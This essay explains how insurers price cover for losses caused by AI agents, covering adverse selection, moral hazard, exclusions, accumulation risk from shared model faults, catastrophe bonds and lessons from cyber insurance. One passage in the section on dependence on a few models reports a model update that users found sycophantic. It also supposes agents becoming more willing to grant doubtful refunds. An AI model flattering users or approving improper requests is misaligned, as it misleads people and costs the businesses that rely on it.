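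Suppose an insurer quotes a company $15,000 a year. The company sees only that price, not how much the insurer expects to pay out. If the loading is 50%, the insurer expects to pay out an average of $10,000 a year, and if it is 200%, $5,000. An insurer charging 25% less than its expected payout to win customers would expect to pay out $20,000.

Liability premiums also have to allow for what courts and legislators may do. Insurance Insider reports that early rulings have held the businesses that deploy AI liable, rather than its developers. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* recounts that the European Commission has withdrawn a proposed directive on AI liability. Trout and colleagues warn that a single appeal ruling could raise losses for many policyholders at once. Unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring parts of the US liability insurance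 market close to collapse in the 1980s. A company may therefore be quoted a high premium for cover against customers' claims even if its agent seldom makes a mistake.

A company's premium also depends on who else buys the policy. Adverse selection occurs when a policy attracts mainly the riskier customers. Suppose half of the companies in a market have good controls and an expected loss of $1,000 a year, while the other half are careless and expect to lose $5,000. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge at least $3,000. If the careful companies leave because this is too much, the premium rises to $5,000. A careful company that then asks for a quote is quoted five times its own expected loss and could wrongly conclude that its agent is dangerous.

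*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) points out that compulsory insurance would keep the careful companies in the market. They would still pay $3,000 unless the insurer learned to identify them as careful.

Insurance can also lead companies to take less care because somebody else pays for the loss, a tendency called moral hazard. If a check costs $1,000 a year and prevents $4,000 of losses, an uninsured company should buy it. A fully insured company whose premium doesn't depend on the check saves $1,000 by dropping it. The company has a reason to keep the check if it bears more than a quarter of those losses itself, or if the insurer verifies the check and lowers the premium by more than $1,000. According to *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, insurers' usual tools reduce moral hazard but don't eliminate it.

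### What each term can reveal

A policy's trigger, the event that makes it pay out, is evidence of which failures the insurer thinks it can verify. Under Munich Re's aiSure, a company guarantees its customers a level of AI performance, and Munich Re backs the guarantee. Both sides can measure whether the AI reached that level. Leung and colleagues judged from public materials that aiSure covered 12 of their 55 threats, compared with 44 for AIUC's policy. aiSure may still be easier to claim on, because a measured shortfall leaves less to argue about than a broad phrase such as "agent failure".

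A policy also has to define what counts as one incident. Trout and colleagues recall that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. Suppose an agent misreads a refund policy and issues 1,000 wrong refunds of $200 each, and the company's retention is $10,000 per incident. The insurer pays $190,000 if the refunds count as one incident, but nothing if they count as 1,000, because each refund is below the retention.

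An insurer sets a retention, the part of each loss the company pays itself, because it wants the company to care about small losses or doesn't want the expense of handling them. The amount isn't an estimate of what the company can afford. An insurer may offer the same $25,000 retention to a company with $5m in the bank and to one that would struggle to find $25,000.

The limit shows how much capital the insurer will risk on one customer. Armilla raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026, but this may be because it found insurers willing to put up more money rather than because agents had become safer.

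Exclusions are the hardest terms to interpret because an insurer may exclude a loss when it expects many claims, does not know what to charge, or thinks another policy should pay. Leung and colleagues treat an exclusion as a market choice, not proof that the risk is uninsurable. In their study, insurers publicly claimed that eight products covered hallucinations, while other insurers excluded generative AI altogether.

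Leung and colleagues found a public position for 461 combinations of threat and product. Of these positions, 52.7% covered the threat, 27.5% were silent on it and 19.7% excluded it. They consider the 52.7% an upper bound because they relied on marketing materials where they couldn't see the policy wording. Even so, one insurer's exclusion is weak evidence against a risk that another insurer will cover.

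### Why an insurer may refuse an affordable loss

Accumulation risk is the danger that one cause will produce losses for many policyholders at once. It can make a risk unattractive to an insurer even if each policyholder could easily bear its own loss.

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 policyholders, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $100,000. The insurer expects to pay for 100 losses, or $10m. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically strays from its average, is:

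$100,000 × √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ $1m

With $13m, the insurer could pay its claims in more than 99% of years. If all 10,000 losses instead came from one shared fault with a 1% chance of occurring each year, the average annual payout would still be $10m, but the insurer would pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1bn in the other.

| Cause of the losses | Average yearly total | Standard deviation | Money the insurer needs | Premium per company |
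|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent faults | $10m | $1m | $13m | $1,030 |
| A separate fault in each of three models, with equal numbers of users | $10m | $57m | $333m | $3,940 |
| One fault shared by everyone | $10m | $99m | $1bn | $10,000 |

The premiums are calculated on the assumption that investors want an average return of 10% a year on their capital, and they exclude the insurer's running costs. With one shared fault, the policyholders pay $100m in premiums and investors supply the other $900m. After average claims of $10m, the investors earn $90m a year, or 10% of their capital.

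In every row, each company has the same 1% chance of losing $100,000. A company that could afford the loss might reasonably pay $1,030 to insure against it, but should probably keep the risk rather than pay $10,000. If the insurer refuses to cover the shared fault, it does so because the fault could also hit the other 9,999 policyholders, so the refusal is not evidence that the company's own loss is intolerable.

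A shared fault can still be worse for a company than an isolated one. The company's suppliers and customers may be in trouble in the same week, and every affected company will want the same specialists to repair its records. A company that expects to borrow to get through a bad month should check whether it could still do so if thousands of others also needed loans.

Real catastrophes also vary in size, which makes the average loss hard to estimate. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) combines a record of 24 cyber catastrophes over 30 years with smaller events from insurance claims. It uses the number of victims as a proxy for the loss and finds that an event ten times larger is five to seven times less likely. Since size grows faster than probability falls, each tenfold step adds 1.4 to 2 times as much to the expected loss as the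 step below it. The average therefore depends mostly on the largest events, about which insurers have the least data. A limit on each policy bounds that uncertainty.

Henderson and colleagues expect a cyber event costing $100bn to $250bn about once every 206 years. They define it as 100 times the largest catastrophe of 2020 to 2024, which implies that the largest one cost no more than $2.5bn. Trout and colleagues estimate that the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, caused by a faulty software update, led to US losses in the tens of billions of dollars. The 206-year estimate evidently depends heavily on how one counts losses.

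### Dependence on a few models

Agents are exposed to shared faults because many depend on the same few vendors. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for more than 80% of the market for models that businesses build into their own software. Three companies supply roughly 60% of the cloud computing that agents run on. Zhu warns that dependence on the same vendors can turn a seemingly local risk into a correlated one for the insurer.

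A fault of this kind can occur without an outage. In 2025, OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later after many users found the model sycophantic. Nobody has linked that update to widespread wrong refunds. But if a similar update made customer-service agents slightly more willing to grant doubtful requests, it could cost thousands of companies money in the same week.

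Some industry practices reduce the danger. Providers run several families of models, which tend to fail in different ways, and Trout and colleagues say that most developers keep a backup with another provider. A backup helps if the first model goes offline, but not if that model keeps running and approves the wrong refunds, because nothing then triggers a switch.

Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers an insurer's accumulated losses from a fault at a model provider. They cite Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who argues that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one customer but can't easily price a provider's mistake that affects many. An executive at Verisk told Claims Journal that some insurers were discussing exclusions for losses that one model or platform causes at many organisations. A company whose policy had such an exclusion would have to count its share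 of those losses as uninsured.

### Pools, catastrophe bonds and state backstops

Several proposals would spread these losses more widely. Companies in the same industry could form a mutual, an insurer they own together, which would pay routine losses from members' contributions and buy outside cover for larger ones. Leung and colleagues think this would work best where the members use AI in similar ways. That similarity is also a weakness, because companies that do the same work may well rely on the same model. Trout proposes a mutual for AI developers, modelled on one that insures nuclear plants and rewards safer operators.

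Insurers could also share their largest claims in a pool for reinsurance, which is insurance that insurers buy for themselves. They would first have to agree on which claims came from the same fault at a provider.

A catastrophe bond passes the loss to investors, who put up money in advance, earn interest, and lose some or all of their money if a defined event occurs. For AI, the event might be an outage lasting more than a set number of hours. This trigger is easy to verify but may not match the losses. A provider could be offline for a day without costing anyone much, or stay online while its model deletes customers' records. According to Leung and colleagues, no AI catastrophe bonds have been issued yet because there is no accepted trigger. Even in cyber insurance, catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cover, according to Trout and colleagues.

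Governments can pay for losses beyond what private insurers will bear. For a US nuclear accident, insurers cover roughly the first $500m and the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13bn, with the government as a backstop. The US terrorism insurance programme is closer to a subsidy, and Trout and colleagues cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. Leung and colleagues expect a government backstop for AI to come last, if at all, because no AI catastrophe has yet forced governments to act. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* instead proposes compulsory insurance for certain uses and expanded punitive damages for uninsurable catastrophic risks.

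These arrangements could make insurance available for a shared fault, but they would not reduce the $100,000 each company loses when its agent fails unless the pool or the government also required better controls.

### The record of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest test of whether insurers' terms are a good guide to risk. Like insurance for AI agents, it began with little data, and Zhu notes that insurers relied on scenarios and measures of exposure before they had many claims. The market was worth nearly $15bn in 2025, but *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) still describes the shortage of incident data as an obstacle to pricing.

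Cyber insurance prices have been a poor guide to risk from one year to the next. In 2019 and 2020, a surge in ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment, surprised insurers, and they raised premiums sharply (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*). A company that had used its 2019 premium to measure its risk would have set aside too little for losses.

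Insurers also had to deal with silent cyber cover, meaning cover for cyber losses under policies written for other risks. The NotPetya attack of 2017, which cost about $10bn worldwide, drew attention to the problem. In 2019 Lloyd's told insurers to state clearly whether their policies covered cyber losses, and the new wording took several years to spread through property, marine and liability insurance. The wording settled who would pay for an attack but did not make companies' computers safer.

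Insurance Insider doubts that the same approach will work as well for AI, which is harder to separate from other risks.

Some evidence suggests that insurers' requirements reduced losses. Trout and colleagues compared the loss ratios of the 20 largest US cyber insurers (the share of premiums each paid out in claims and legal defence). The gap between the best and worst quarters of these insurers widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, which the researchers attribute partly to better selection and control of risks. In a German survey, cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years at insured businesses, compared with 250% across the economy.

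Neither result isolates the effect of the requirements. An insurer can improve its loss ratio by turning away risky customers, whose losses then occur elsewhere. German businesses that buy insurance may already have been more careful. A slower rise also doesn't show that their losses were smaller.

The clearest success of insurers' requirements is multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login. Tech Policy Press links its spread to insurers' worries about cyber risk. But Schwarcz and Wolff point out that a company can truthfully tell its insurer that it uses multi-factor authentication while leaving it off for some older accounts. Insurers rely mainly on questionnaires, which don't reveal such gaps. Overall, insurers' requirements probably reduced losses somewhat, and by more where insurers checked that companies met them.

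Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurance pays for 28% of an insured company's losses in the average breach. Across the economy, it pays for between 1% and 10% of losses.

### Optimists and sceptics

Trout and colleagues believe that large companies could buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if insurers shared data, agreed on wording and tested agents properly. Many of the people behind this forecast would gain from such a market. They include staff of AIUC, the insurers QBE and Generali, the brokers Aon and Tysers, and OpenAI and Anthropic, though the listed authors don't necessarily endorse every claim. AIUC's co-founders also helped write *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* (Trout, Dattani and Kvist), which makes a similar case.

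Schwarcz and Wolff, two academics who favour regulation, expect AI insurance to repeat the failures of cyber insurance. Most cyber insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, because inspecting its systems takes money and expertise. Insurers competing for customers in a fast-growing market have reason to skip the inspection. Safer companies then pay the same as careless ones, so the premium gives neither a reason to improve.

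In reply, Trout argues that crude pricing can still be useful. Cyber insurance is profitable overall, and a premium that rises with a company's size or its use of AI discourages excessive use. Testing AI systems also costs insurers less than testing nuclear plants. Trout says the research came before the job at AIUC and that AIUC didn't pay for it.

The point about profitability is sound, but it makes a quote less informative about a particular company's risk. An insurer that prices by revenue and industry can make money across 10,000 customers without knowing anything about one company's refund agent, so its quote mostly reflects the average company of that size and type.

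Insurers that test each agent may offer more informative prices. For now, a large customer that pays for a full audit is more likely to get such a price than a shop that fills in an online form. Both sides want governments to require companies to report serious AI incidents, which would give insurers and their customers better data.

### Learning from a quote or a refusal

A company can find out whether its insurer prices an agent's permissions by asking for quotes at different spending limits. Suppose its agent may pay invoices of up to $100,000, and the company asks what the premium would be with a cap of $10,000. If the premium doesn't change, the insurer probably isn't taking the limit into account. If it falls by $8,000, the company has a useful estimate of what the higher limit costs.

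A company can also use the prices of different limits to check its assumptions about large losses. If raising the limit from $1m to $2m adds $20,000 to the premium, and half of that is loading, the insurer expects to pay an average of $10,000 a year in claims on the extra cover. That is equivalent to a 1% yearly chance of a loss that uses all of the extra $1m. A company that had assumed 0.1% should ask the underwriter about the difference. The underwriter may know of incidents the company has never heard of, or may be adding a large margin for uncertainty.

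The meaning of an insurer's refusal depends on the reason for it. If the insurer tested the agent and found that it paid duplicate invoices, the company should fix the fault whether or not it still wants insurance. If the insurer has stopped covering all generative AI, the company has learned nothing about its own agent. If the insurer already has too many customers using the same model, the company may still be able to bear the loss itself, or another insurer may be able to cover it.

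An insurer's willingness to cover a risk can also mislead, because the insurer may later withdraw the cover. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5bn, they restricted terrorism cover or stopped selling it, and major building projects halted because their lenders required that cover. A company that lets its agent risk $2m because it has insurance for $1.9m needs to know what it will do if the insurer doesn't renew. It may have to reduce the agent's permissions on the day the policy ends.

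Two companies can run the same agent and receive the same quote but need different limits on their losses. One might have $5m in reserve, while the other would miss its payroll after losing $100,000. Neither can use the quote to set its limit, because the quote reflects what the insurer expects to pay, which is the same for both.
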